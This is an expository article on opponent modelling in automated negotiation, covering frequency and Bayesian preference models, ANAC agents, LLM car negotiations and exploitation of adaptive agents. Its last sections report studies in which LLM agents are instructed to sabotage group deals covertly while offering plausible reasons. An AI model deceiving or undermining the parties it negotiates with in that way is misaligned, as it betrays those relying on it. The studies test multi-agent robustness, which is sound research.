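An opponent model can estimate the counterpart's preferences, reservation value or strategy. In the buyer and seller example, the buyer could use a model of the seller's preferences to identify a low price with slow delivery as a promising offer. The buyer could learn from the seller's reservation value not to expect more, because the two outcomes the buyer likes better leave the seller with no gain. The buyer could use a model of the seller's strategy to judge whether waiting is likely to bring a better offer.

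All of this is hard to learn in one session. In *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) write that a negotiation usually lasts 5 to 30 moves and that a single offer reveals little. For that reason, most earlier researchers had tried to learn only one thing at a time, such as the reservation value in a negotiation over price alone. Hindriks and Tykhonov think learning a whole strategy takes data from several negotiations in a row.

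ANAC entrants have mostly modelled their opponents' preferences. Renting found few that tried to learn the opponent's strategy. One exception was MetaAgent, from 2012, which used a pre-trained classifier to pick an earlier entrant's strategy based on the scenario and the opponent's first moves. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues survey opponent-modelling techniques in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* and group them by learning method. Two methods for learning preferences dominate in the competition.

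### Counting offers

A frequency model rests on two guesses about behaviour. A counterpart probably offers the values it likes more often than the ones it dislikes, and it probably holds firm on the issues that matter most to it. HardHeaded, the 2011 winner, used a model of this kind. A simplified version works as follows:

1. For each issue, count how often the counterpart kept the same value from one offer to the next. An issue's share of the total count is its estimated weight.
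2. For each value, count how often it appeared, and divide by the count for the most common value of that issue. The result is the value's estimated score.
3. Combine the scores and weights in an additive utility function.

Suppose the seller makes these five offers:

| Offer | Price | Delivery | Seller's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Slow | 1.00 |
| 2 | High | Slow | 1.00 |
| 3 | Middle | Slow | 0.80 |
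| 4 | Middle | Slow | 0.80 |
| 5 | High | Normal | 0.70 |

In the four steps between offers, the price stayed the same twice and the delivery three times, so the estimated weights are 2/5 = 0.4 for price and 3/5 = 0.6 for delivery. These match the seller's true weights, which is luck with so few offers. The high price appeared three times, the middle price twice and the low price never, so their scores are 1, 0.67 and 0. Slow, normal and fast delivery get 1, 0.25 and 0.

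| Price | Delivery | Estimated utility for the seller | True utility for the seller | Utility for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fast | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Low | Normal | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Low | Slow | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Middle | Fast | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Middle | Normal | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Middle | Slow | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| High | Fast | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| High | Normal | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
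| High | Slow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The average error is about 0.06. A buyer that wants a deal worth around 0.7 to itself would now propose a low price with slow delivery, which scores 0.60 for the seller, rather than a middle price with fast delivery, which scores 0.27, even though the seller has never mentioned a low price. The model's estimate for a high price with normal delivery is 0.15 too low, but this doesn't hurt the buyer, because it would never propose a deal worth so little to itself. The buyer only needs the model to rank correctly the few offers it is choosing between.

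The same method learns almost nothing from a seller that makes one offer five times. If that offer is the middle price with slow delivery, neither issue ever changes, so both get a weight of 0.5, and every value the seller has not offered scores 0. A low price with slow delivery and a middle price with fast delivery then both score 0.5, so the buyer still cannot tell which the seller prefers. The seller's favourite outcome, a high price with slow delivery, also scores only 0.5. A seller that knows about the model could even choose its offers to mislead it.

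### Weighing hypotheses

A Bayesian model starts with a list of hypotheses about what the counterpart wants and updates the probability of each as offers arrive. In Hindriks and Tykhonov's version, each hypothesis ranks the issues by importance, with weights in proportion to rank, so two issues get weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Each hypothesis also specifies whether the counterpart's score on each issue rises steadily across the range, falls steadily, or peaks somewhere in between. For price and delivery, with three values each, this makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 hypotheses.

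An offer does not show how much it is worth to the party making it, so the model needs an assumption about that. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the counterpart opens with its favourite outcome and then gives up 0.05 in every round:

expected utility of offer t = 1 − 0.05t

For each hypothesis, the model calculates what the latest offer would be worth to the counterpart if the hypothesis were true, and compares this with the expected figure:

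P(offer | hypothesis) ∝ exp(−(utility under the hypothesis − expected utility)² ÷ 2σ²)

σ sets how far the counterpart may stray from the assumed path before an offer counts as strong evidence against a hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by the likelihood of the offer under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The agent estimates an outcome's value to the counterpart by averaging its value under all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities.

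Suppose the buyer knows that the seller likes high prices and slow delivery, but not which matters more to the seller. Let σ be 0.15 and let each ranking start at 50%. The seller opens with a high price and slow delivery, which is worth 1 to the seller under both rankings, so the buyer learns nothing. The seller then offers the middle price with slow delivery. The model predicts an offer worth 0.95, and this one is worth 0.83 if delivery matters more and 0.67 if price does. Since 0.83 is closer to 0.95, the buyer's confidence that delivery matters more rises to 81%.

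The assumption about concessions misleads the buyer if the seller now stops conceding. The model keeps predicting 0.90, then 0.85, then 0.80, while the seller repeats its second offer. At first the repetition raises the buyer's confidence further, to 98%. As the predicted figure falls towards 0.67, confidence falls too, returning to 50% once the seller has made the same offer nine times. After the tenth time, the buyer is 86% sure, wrongly, that price matters more to the seller.

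Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their model in an agent that looks for offers the counterpart would like better at no loss to itself, and concedes only when it finds none. In a domain with four issues and 810,000 outcomes, the agent got a utility of 0.83 as the dealer and left the buyer 0.76. A simple conceding strategy with no knowledge of the buyer got 0.64 and left the buyer 0.56. The two also bid differently, which may explain some of the gap, and the buyer used a single strategy throughout. The Bayesian agent's lead was much smaller over Trade-Off, a strategy that did not learn the buyer's preferences but had public information about which values resemble one another. Trade-Off got 0.78 and left the buyer 0.77.

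The number of hypotheses also grows quickly, reaching about 214 billion for ten issues with three shapes each. The scalable version of the model therefore updates each issue's weight and shape separately, holding the rest at their current best estimates. On a domain with ten issues and 7.1 million outcomes, it performed similarly to Trade-Off.

Later work on Bayesian models has tried to relax the assumption about concessions. In *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, Chang and Fujita argue that most preference-learning methods cannot handle a wide range of opponents because the methods assume too much about how an opponent concedes. Their Bayesian model uses a more general assumption. Greater generality can slow learning, however. In Hindriks and Tykhonov's model, a larger σ tolerates more kinds of behaviour but makes the agent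 learn less from each offer, and a session may contain few offers.

### What an opponent model adds

An accurate model may still be worth little, so the only way to find its value is to compare results with and without it. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues did this for six models, four frequency and two Bayesian, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*. They put each model into the same four time-dependent agents, which ranged from a very late conceder (e = 0.1) to an early one (e = 2). Like HardHeaded, these agents used the model only to choose among offers they valued about equally. The researchers also ran the agents with no model and with a perfect model that contained the counterpart's true utility function.

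These agents met eight opponents in seven scenarios with between 27 and 188,160 outcomes, over 17,920 sessions in total. Some sessions had a limit of three minutes of real time, so an agent with a slow model made fewer offers. In the others, the clock stopped while an agent was computing.

| Opponent model | Type | Average utility, three-minute deadline | Average rounds, three-minute deadline | Average utility, clock stopped |
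|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Full knowledge | 0.7285 | 7,220 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded | Frequency | 0.7260 | 7,218 | 0.7196 |
| Agent X | Frequency | 0.7257 | 7,231 | 0.7191 |
| N.A.S.H. | Frequency | 0.7257 | 7,198 | 0.7192 |
| IAMhaggler | Bayesian | 0.7178 | 7,004 | 0.7111 |
| Smith | Frequency | 0.7156 | 4,745 | 0.7199 |
| None | None | 0.7125 | 7,352 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable Bayesian | Bayesian | 0.7077 | 4,836 | 0.7124 |

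Speed explains part of the ranking. The Smith model was the best of the six when computation time didn't count toward the deadline. When it did, the model was among the worst, because it was so slow that agents completed about a third fewer rounds. The scalable Bayesian model helped a little when computation time didn't count, but otherwise left agents worse off than having no model.

Speed doesn't fully explain the difference, because all four frequency models also beat both Bayesian ones with the clock stopped. Baarslag and colleagues attribute the rest to the frequency models' weaker assumptions. One opponent, IAMcrazyHaggler, picked its offers at random. A frequency model estimates that such an opponent values all its past offers about equally, which is correct in this case, and HardHeaded's model added 0.039 to the agents' score. A Bayesian model treats the same random offers as a series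 of concessions, so its estimates get worse as it receives more of them. Both Bayesian models did slightly worse than no model against this opponent. The scalable one did worst of all against an agent that made offers in order from its best outcome to its worst, lowering its user's score by 0.054.

By Renting's account, frequency models became the usual choice in the competition because they perform well and are easy to understand.

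### Why better knowledge gained so little

Perfect knowledge of the counterpart's preferences raised the average score by only 0.016, or about 2%. HardHeaded's model, which relied on counting alone, achieved 84% of that gain, so better learning could have added very little in this experiment.

One reason is that the model did not affect how much the agents demanded. An agent could gain only if the counterpart accepted sooner, before the agent had conceded further. The agents that conceded latest gained the most from perfect knowledge (0.018, compared with 0.014 for the earliest conceders), probably because they had fewer acceptable deals to propose at any moment and more to lose by missing one.

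The deals were also already close to efficient. Without a model, the average deal lay 0.006 from the nearest Pareto-efficient outcome, and perfect knowledge of the opponent reduced the distance to 0.001. With more than 7,000 rounds in a session, an agent that knows nothing about its opponent can find a good trade by making many offers. MiCRO, which has no opponent model, also relies on being able to make many offers.

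Gains varied widely around the average. Perfect knowledge added about 0.001 in the small scenarios and 0.041 in Travel, the largest. Gains were also higher where the typical outcome was far from efficient, because an uninformed guess was more likely to waste value there. But Travel was the only scenario in the largest size class and also had many inefficient outcomes, so seven scenarios are too few to separate the effect of size from that of inefficiency.

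The choice of opponent mattered at least as much. Perfect knowledge of the opponent added 0.068 against Gahboninho but only 0.002 against HardHeaded. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that HardHeaded's own opponent model already led it to propose efficient deals, which left little for the other side's model to improve. If so, an opponent model helps less as more negotiators have one.

### Language models with the right answer in the prompt

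A language model can infer a counterpart's preferences from its messages as well as its offers, and it has a good deal of general knowledge about what buyers and sellers usually want. Cosentino and colleagues tested whether a model can use such knowledge. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, model, interior and warranty. Each side had private weights for these terms, which changed from trial to trial. The researchers ran 100 trials in each of four conditions: neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both sides received a summary of the other's priorities.

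The summary sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible. It came with advice on exploiting them, such as demanding something in return for every critical item and proposing terms just good enough for the other side to accept. The prompt included an instruction about things the other side valued and the agent did not: "Never give them away for free."

Utility runs from 0 for no deal to 1 for a party's ideal contract. The reported utilities cover only the trials that ended in agreement, while the last two columns count failed trials as 0.

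| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal | Buyer, all trials | Seller, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer got better terms and the seller got slightly worse ones. The seller's loss of 0.044 could be due to chance, but the seller showed no sign of the gain the information should have brought. With failed trials included, the buyer's advantage disappears and the seller's loss grows. Giving the information only to the buyer changed almost nothing.

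Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 produced the same pattern for sellers. When only the seller knew the other party's priorities, the seller lost 0.016 and the buyer gained 0.070. When only the buyer knew the seller's priorities, the buyer lost 0.013. Across both language models, a party with this one-sided knowledge never improved its result by more than 0.016.

When both Qwen3 agents had the information, their combined utility rose from 1.096 to 1.148 and their deals moved closer to the efficient ones. The buyer got most of the value.

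### Accurate beliefs, weak trades

An agent that misread or forgot the summary would also fail to profit, so Cosentino and colleagues checked what the agents believed. Both language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Another language model listed every statement in this reasoning about what the other side wanted. A statement counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction, such as a lower price.

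Among informed buyers, more than 70% of such statements were correct by the middle of the negotiation. One informed buyer noted before the first offer that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and liked annual servicing, which were the seller's top three priorities. This mainly tests reading, because informed agents had the answer in their prompt. Agents without the summary also did better than chance, which is better evidence of inference.

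The researchers then compared each offer with the agent's previous one. Their first measure records how far the offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted. The second records whether the same move improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. In the smaller example, suppose the buyer has proposed a middle price with normal delivery, worth 0.50 to each side. If it switches to slow delivery, which the seller wants, and asks for nothing in return, the seller gets 0.80 and the buyer 0.35. If it instead trades slow delivery for a low price, the seller gets 0.60 and the buyer 0.70.

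Qwen3 rarely made trades of the second kind. On turns when an agent moved towards the other side's wishes, its gain on its own priorities was usually near zero or negative. The gain was lowest for a side that had the information when the other did not. Qwen3 sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to withhold what they believed the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating in both roles, so only the buyers' firmness seems specific to Qwen3.

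This measure can underrate sensible bargaining. It counts only gains within the same offer, although negotiators often concede on one turn and receive something on the next. A MiCRO agent would also score badly, because each new offer it makes is worth no more to it than the one before, even though two MiCRO agents reach efficient deals in many domains.

The final contracts are stronger evidence. When the two sides wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that gave way on the car model or interior did not make up the loss in the price, which differed by less than $1,000 from the price in deals where the buyer gave way. Final prices followed the first price mentioned much more closely than they followed how much either side cared about price.

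The instructions may partly explain the sellers' softness. Every agent's prompt stressed that making a deal was important and that any deal above the reservation value, which was the utility of the worst contract the agent could sign, was better than none. But buyers had the same instructions, which also told both sides not to give anything away without a return. The sellers followed the advice to make a deal much better than the advice against conceding without a return.

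### Making agents state a trade first

The agents may have known the other side's priorities but neglected to ask for anything in return. To test whether a reminder would be enough to fix this, Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to fill in a short plan before each offer, with a feature to concede, a feature to demand and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

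| Condition | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Distance from an efficient deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, no plan | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5% |
| Uninformed, plan | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Informed, no plan | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Informed, plan | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 20% |

The plan did not make deals more efficient, whether or not the agents had information, and it had no clear benefit in the repeat with DeepSeek-R1. Cosentino and colleagues stress that failed negotiations among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%, but this is weak evidence. The first experiment included the same uninformed condition without a plan, and 13% of its trials failed there, compared with 5% here, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

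Two negotiators can each plan sensibly and still make no progress. In one exchange, a buyer offered to settle the down payment at 15% in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it would include the accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. The seller's package did not build on the buyer's, and the two were no closer to a deal.

Because both sides always used the plan, the experiment does not show whether one side would benefit from planning against a counterpart that did not. It also tested only planning one offer at a time. To use knowledge of the other side fully, an agent would have to consider how the counterpart will probably respond and what to propose after that.

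### Two ways to fail

The programs and the language models both gained little from knowing about their opponents, but for different reasons. In the competition experiments, the agents used every estimate of their opponent in the same mechanical way. A good estimate improved their offers slightly, but they might have done better without one that was bad or took too long to compute. Even a perfect estimate added little, because the agents could find efficient deals by trying thousands of offers.

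The language models had a good estimate of what the other side wanted but no fixed procedure for using it. A time-dependent program sets its demand before it uses its opponent model, so information about the other side's wishes cannot lead it to ask for less. A language model doesn't separate these steps, and the sellers in the car experiment seem to have treated a description of the buyer's wishes as a list of things to give. *Used Car Salesbots?* similarly found that agents opened with more modest demands when they knew the other side's reservation price.

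A better learning method would help an agent that estimates its counterpart's preferences poorly, but not one that fails to use preferences already given in its prompt. Developers can find out which problem they have by running the agent with no information about those preferences, with its own estimate of them, and with the true preferences, as Baarslag and colleagues did. If the true preferences help much more than the estimate, the estimate is poor. If even the true preferences don't help, as in the car negotiations, the problem is how the agent uses them.

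Some developers already keep their estimate of the opponent separate from the conversation. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) simulated six countries bargaining over tariffs and trade shares. Their language-model agent, TACTIC, used fixed rules to keep a short profile of each counterpart's trust, predictability and tendency to concede, and turned the profile into a plan before writing any message. Countries run by TACTIC finished with an average economic score of 68.8, against 57.1 for those run by a language model that only reasoned step by step. The comparison does not isolate the value of the profiles, because TACTIC also stored the outcomes of its earlier agreements.

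The 2% gain in the competition experiments does not carry over to language models. It depended on sessions with thousands of rounds, and a conversation of ten or twenty turns gives an agent far less chance to find a good trade by chance. Knowing the counterpart's priorities should therefore be worth more in a short conversation, provided the agent can use them. The success of frequency models over Bayesian ones is untested in such short exchanges, which give frequency models less repetition to count and give a Bayesian model's wrong assumptions about concessions less time to do harm. A counterpart may also state its priorities outright, which would make both methods less important if the agent could trust the statement.

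Language models can use estimates of a counterpart's preferences as the programs did, with some changes. When several offers are worth the same to the agent, choosing the one it expects the counterpart to like best is as sound for a language model as for a program, because a wrong estimate does not lower the agent's own demand. Cosentino and colleagues asked their agents to reason about trades in words, but did not test an agent that fixed its demand first.

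## Adapting to a counterpart, and being led by it

An agent that uses its opponent model only to choose among offers it values equally loses little when the model is wrong. Many agents also change how much they demand in response to the counterpart's behavior. This can win deals that a fixed strategy would miss, but it gives the counterpart some control over those demands.

### The steering argument

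An adaptive agent changes its behaviour according to what it observes. In a negotiation, much of what it observes is the counterpart's behaviour, such as its offers, refusals and timing. A counterpart that knows how the agent responds can therefore act to produce the response it wants.

The weakest premise is that the counterpart knows the rule. ANAC entrants can't read each other's code before the tournament, but they can guess that many agents will concede more to a stubborn opponent. If they meet the same agent repeatedly, they can test that guess.

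A counterpart can steer an agent without hurting it. A tit-for-tat agent is easy to steer because it returns concessions, but the counterpart has to make a concession of its own to get each one. Steering becomes dangerous when the agent's rules reward conduct that requires the counterpart to give up less than the reward is worth.

Suppose the buyer and the seller from the earlier example meet many times. Each side gets 0.30 when they fail to agree. The buyer at first insists on a low price with slow delivery, worth 0.70 to the buyer and 0.60 to the seller. After three failed negotiations in a row, the buyer decides that the seller can't do better than the middle price with slow delivery. From then on it accepts that deal, worth 0.35 to the buyer and 0.80 to the seller.

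Over n sessions, a seller that agrees from the start earns 0.60n. A seller that refuses three times first earns:

3 × 0.30 + 0.80 × (n − 3) = 0.80n − 1.50

Refusing pays if n is above 7.5, so from eight sessions onward. Over 50 sessions, the totals are:

| Seller's conduct | Seller's total | Buyer's total |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees from the start | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Refuses three times, then gets its price | 38.5 | 17.4 |

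The buyer loses half its total although it never accepts a deal below its reservation value.

The buyer's rule makes some sense, because a seller with another customer, whose offer is worth 0.70 to the seller, would also refuse the low price, and the buyer would see the same refusals. The buyer gains 0.05 per session by softening towards that seller, but loses 0.35 by softening towards one that is only pretending. Leaving aside the three failed sessions, the rule benefits the buyer only if more than seven in eight sellers really can't accept the low price.

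More patience would help the buyer. If it softens after k failures, steering it is worthwhile only when the number of sessions, n, is above 2.5k, so in a series of 50 sessions the buyer would have to hold out for 20 failures to prevent this. Against a seller that really can't accept the low price, the buyer would lose only 0.85 in total from the 17 extra failures, because the deal it misses each time is barely better for it than no deal.

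### Competition agents that adapt

Gahboninho, the runner-up in 2011, tested whether its opponent was adapting and tried to profit if it was. Ben Adar, Sofy and Elimelech, in *Gahboninho*, say their agent pressures the opponent and adjusts its own stubbornness to the opponent's behaviour. According to Baarslag and colleagues, the agent first lowered its demand steadily to 0.9 and judged the opponent's willingness to concede from the variation in its offers. Gahboninho then gave up almost nothing more if the opponent conceded or adapted, but gave way to avoid a breakdown if the opponent was even more stubborn.

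Baarslag and colleagues describe adapting to a counterpart as working out whether it is a teacher, which holds its course and lets others adjust, or a learner, which adjusts. Gahboninho scored 0.912 to IAMhaggler2011's 0.634 when they met, with IAMhaggler2011 planning its concessions around a forecast of Gahboninho's. Gahboninho became the learner against HardHeaded, which followed a pre-set schedule, and scored 0.574 to HardHeaded's 0.706.

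That result qualifies Gahboninho's reputation for being hard to exploit. Against Gahboninho, HardHeaded earned only 0.010 less than Nice Tit-for-Tat, the best reply, but left Gahboninho with 0.154 less than Nice Tit-for-Tat did. A counterpart that chose HardHeaded for almost any secondary reason would have seriously reduced Gahboninho's utility while giving up little of its own.

In their review of the first six competitions, Baarslag and colleagues report that CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner, tried to avoid exploitation while using a method based on reinforcement learning to make each proposal as acceptable as possible. They also conclude that programs gain nothing by being too nice, because uncooperative opponents exploit them. CUHKAgent's victory fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, since the agent also differed from its rivals in other ways.

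According to Renting, Tjaronchery10Agent, from 2022, refused to concede in its first few sessions with each opponent, to teach the opponent to accept bad offers. If this hadn't worked after three sessions, it became slightly more willing to concede, and it could repeat the adjustment later. It earned 0.898 against DreamTeam109Agent, which lowered its standards after poor results, but only 0.261 against MiCRO, which has no memory and stops conceding when its opponent does. Tjaronchery10Agent finished 17th of 19. Its rule resembles the buyer's in the example, so an opponent willing to fail repeatedly could have taught it to concede.

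SuperAgent, from the same year, divided each session into time slots and recorded the average value of the offers it received in each. It used these averages as minimum demands in later sessions, so an opponent could in principle lower them by making poor offers early on. Near the deadline SuperAgent became friendlier, but it randomised this behaviour so that opponents couldn't rely on it.

Randomness can protect an agent even from a counterpart that knows the rule. Suppose the seller makes the last offer of a session, and the buyer accepts the middle price with slow delivery with probability q. Demanding that price earns the seller 0.80q + 0.30(1 − q) on average, while offering the low price earns it 0.60 for certain, so the demand is worthwhile only if q is above 0.6. A buyer that accepts half the time therefore gives the seller no reason to demand the middle price, and still gets, on average,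 half of the small gain available from a seller that can't offer more.

### What memory was worth in 2022

Most editions of ANAC's main league have made agents start every session afresh. In 2013 they could store information between sessions but didn't know whom they were facing. An agent that learned from one stubborn opponent to concede more would therefore have conceded more to everyone, so the stubborn opponent's rivals would have benefited too. The 2021 and 2022 editions let agents recognise each opponent. Only two of the eight entries in 2021 learned between sessions, which Renting blames on complicated rules for storing data. With simpler rules in 2022, 11 of 19 did.

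To measure the effect, Renting ran the 2022 tournament again and erased every agent's stored data after each session. The ranks of the 11 learning agents changed as follows:

| Agent | Rank with memory | Rank without memory |
|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 1 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 2 | 4 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3 | 17 |
| SuperAgent | 4 | 2 |
| CompromisingAgent | 6 | 6 |
| LearningAgent | 7 | 18 |
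| AgentFO2 | 9 | 5 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 11 | 9 |
| PinarAgent | 12 | 13 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 17 | 19 |
| SmartAgent | 19 | 8 |

Renting concludes that learning helped, because the top four agents all learned and the learning agents averaged 0.67 with memory on, against 0.62 for the others. But different teams wrote the two groups of agents, and only five of the 11 ranked higher with memory than without it. Four ranked lower, and two stayed where they were.

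The experiment removed every agent's memory at the same time, so it can't show how much each agent gained from its own. SmartAgent may have fallen to last place because it drew the wrong lessons from past sessions or because its opponents learned effectively. Some agents also depended on memory to work properly. Without stored data, Tjaronchery10Agent treated every session as its first with that opponent, so it presumably kept refusing to concede. DreamTeam109Agent used past sessions to estimate how many rounds were left, so part of its large gain may have come from better timing rather than from understanding its opponents.

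A better average score also doesn't show that memory made an agent harder to exploit. DreamTeam109Agent gained more places than any other agent but was still the easiest of the top five to exploit.

Renting also ran the tournament for 1,000 rounds instead of 50 (342,000 sessions). Scores changed noticeably until about round 400, and the later changes were small but still large enough to alter the ranking. The official tournament had therefore ended long before the learning agents stabilized. AgentFO2, which sorted its opponents into types and adjusted its minimum demand for each type, did steadily worse as the rounds went on.

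These agents learned by negotiating with whichever opponents had entered. Renting suspects that learning helps mainly when there are weak opponents to exploit, because MiCRO did best in the meta-game without learning anything. No entrant in 2022 had studied a particular rival's learning rule in advance, so the results are little evidence of how these agents would fare against an opponent that had.

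### Departing from a safe strategy by a limited amount

Game theorists have studied a similar problem in poker. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, so one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. But it doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent, and a player that departs from it to do so becomes exploitable. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average.

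Rock, paper, scissors illustrates the choice. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and an opponent has been playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Average gain if the opponent's habit is real | Average loss to an opponent that knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.025 | 0.10 |
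| 33.3%, 43.3%, 23.3% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper earns the most against an opponent with a habit of playing rock, but the opponent may have faked the habit and be about to switch to scissors. Two other strategies risk only a tenth as much. One chooses equally among the three moves most of the time and plays paper the rest. The other always mixes the three moves, but plays paper more than a third of the time and scissors correspondingly less. The second strategy earns twice as much from the habit as the first.

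A restricted Nash response is a systematic way to find such compromises. The player assumes that the opponent will follow the predicted pattern with probability p and otherwise play in its own best interest, and then works out the best strategy against that opponent. With p = 0 this is the equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is the full best response to the prediction. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example from Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker. Against one flawed opponent, the strategy for p = 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain and was 6% as exploitable as the full best response.

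Li and Huang's own method adds a budget for how much the player is willing to risk:

1. The agent counts the opponent's actions and treats a habit as real only when the evidence places it clearly away from equilibrium play.
2. It assumes the smallest deviation that is consistent with the evidence.
3. It calculates restricted responses for several values of p.
4. For each one, it works out how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and it plays the strategy only if that amount is within the budget.

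The final check doesn't use the opponent model, so an opponent that fakes a habit can make the agent miss a gain but can't push its expected loss beyond the budget. Li and Huang audited 36,000 hands, and all of them stayed within the budget. A simpler method that used the same evidence but mixed the equilibrium strategy with a full best response exceeded the budget by a factor of more than 13 in Leduc hold'em.

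### Why the guarantee doesn't reach bargaining

The same guarantee would give a bargaining agent almost no protection, because a counterpart can refuse every deal, and then no strategy earns more than the reservation value. The buyer in the steering example was guaranteed its reservation value throughout and still lost half its total.

An equilibrium strategy is not a safe fallback in a negotiation either, because it works only if the counterpart also follows the equilibrium, as MiCRO's failures against ProcrastinAgent showed. In a zero-sum game, it would protect the player whatever the opponent did.

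A more useful budget would limit the loss to a counterpart that maximizes its own profit. The agent would need to know the counterpart's payoffs to calculate this, and those are private in nearly every negotiation. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests extending restricted Nash responses to games that are not zero-sum by assuming that each opponent plays as modeled with some probability and otherwise plays its best reply. This is a reasonable hedge, but the safety result the paper cites covers only repeated two-player zero-sum games.

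The principle makes sense even without the proof. An agent can start from a strategy that is acceptable against any counterpart and limit how far experience changes it. For example, if the buyer never lets its demand fall below 0.50, it will not accept the middle price with slow delivery, and the seller gains nothing by refusing three times.

### Language models with a saboteur at the table

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes LLM-Deliberation, an early test of language models among hostile parties. In the game, six parties discussed five issues about a building project, with 720 possible deals. After 24 turns, the project's proposer put forward a final deal, which had to satisfy at least five parties, including the proposer and the party that controlled the budget.

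In the basic version, every agent had instructions to prefer any acceptable deal to none. In the greedy version, at least one agent tried to get as much as possible for itself. In the sabotage version, one agent scored more from failure than from any deal, and had instructions to isolate another party by backing proposals that party would oppose. Some saboteurs had a named target and others chose their own. The remaining agents had no information about these motives.

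*LLM-Deliberation* (Abdelnabi, 2024) reports that greedy agents proposed deals better for themselves, saboteurs proposed deals worse for the group, and those with a target proposed deals worse for the target. The groups agreed less often. Cooperative agents also changed their behaviour in response, sometimes favouring the greedy agent's demands.

One result from the basic version suggests why. When GPT-4 agents were prompted to infer what the others wanted before proposing a deal, 81% of games succeeded, compared with 60% without that step. Considering what the others want helps a cooperative group reach a deal, but it also gives a greedy party more influence over the proposals. GPT-4 is long out of date, and these agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could adapt only within a single negotiation.

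### Trust carried from one game to the next

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave agents a memory. Five parties played 20 different negotiation games in a row, and a deal needed four votes. One party had the secret goal of making every game fail, but it had to give plausible reasons for its votes. There was always a deal that the other four could accept and pass without the saboteur's vote. Depending on the setting, one or two of these four were hard bargainers, which held out for more than their minimum.

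After each game, every agent rated its trust in each of the others between 0 and 1. Only these scores carried over to the next game. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores: a statistical formula that the model supplied with evidence, a fixed set of behavioural measures, and the model's free judgement. They focused on the reasoning versions of Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, because the other models either reached a deal nearly every time even without trust scores or often accepted deals below their limits.

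The agents identified the saboteur quickly. With two hard bargainers, they gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments by the fifth game. The scores alone didn't significantly raise the percentage of games that ended in a deal. The table shows this percentage for the free-judgement method and the comparison conditions.

| What the honest agents received | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
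|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| Scores only | 47.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Scores and instructions for using them | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| Instructions, every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 49.0 |
| Instructions, random scores | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 55.5 |

Grok improved in both settings when it also had instructions on how to use the scores. The instructions did little without informative scores, so their effect wasn't simply to make the agents agree more. Better scores don't explain the improvement either. Against one hard bargainer, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok agents the instructions with scores formed earlier without the instructions, and agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. Gemini formed more accurate scores than Grok under the free-judgement method but benefited less.

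With two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's included a proposal that every honest party could have accepted, but that one hard bargainer rejected along with the saboteur. That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote would decide the matter. Cosentino and colleagues found the same gap between what a negotiator knows and what it uses in their study of car negotiations.

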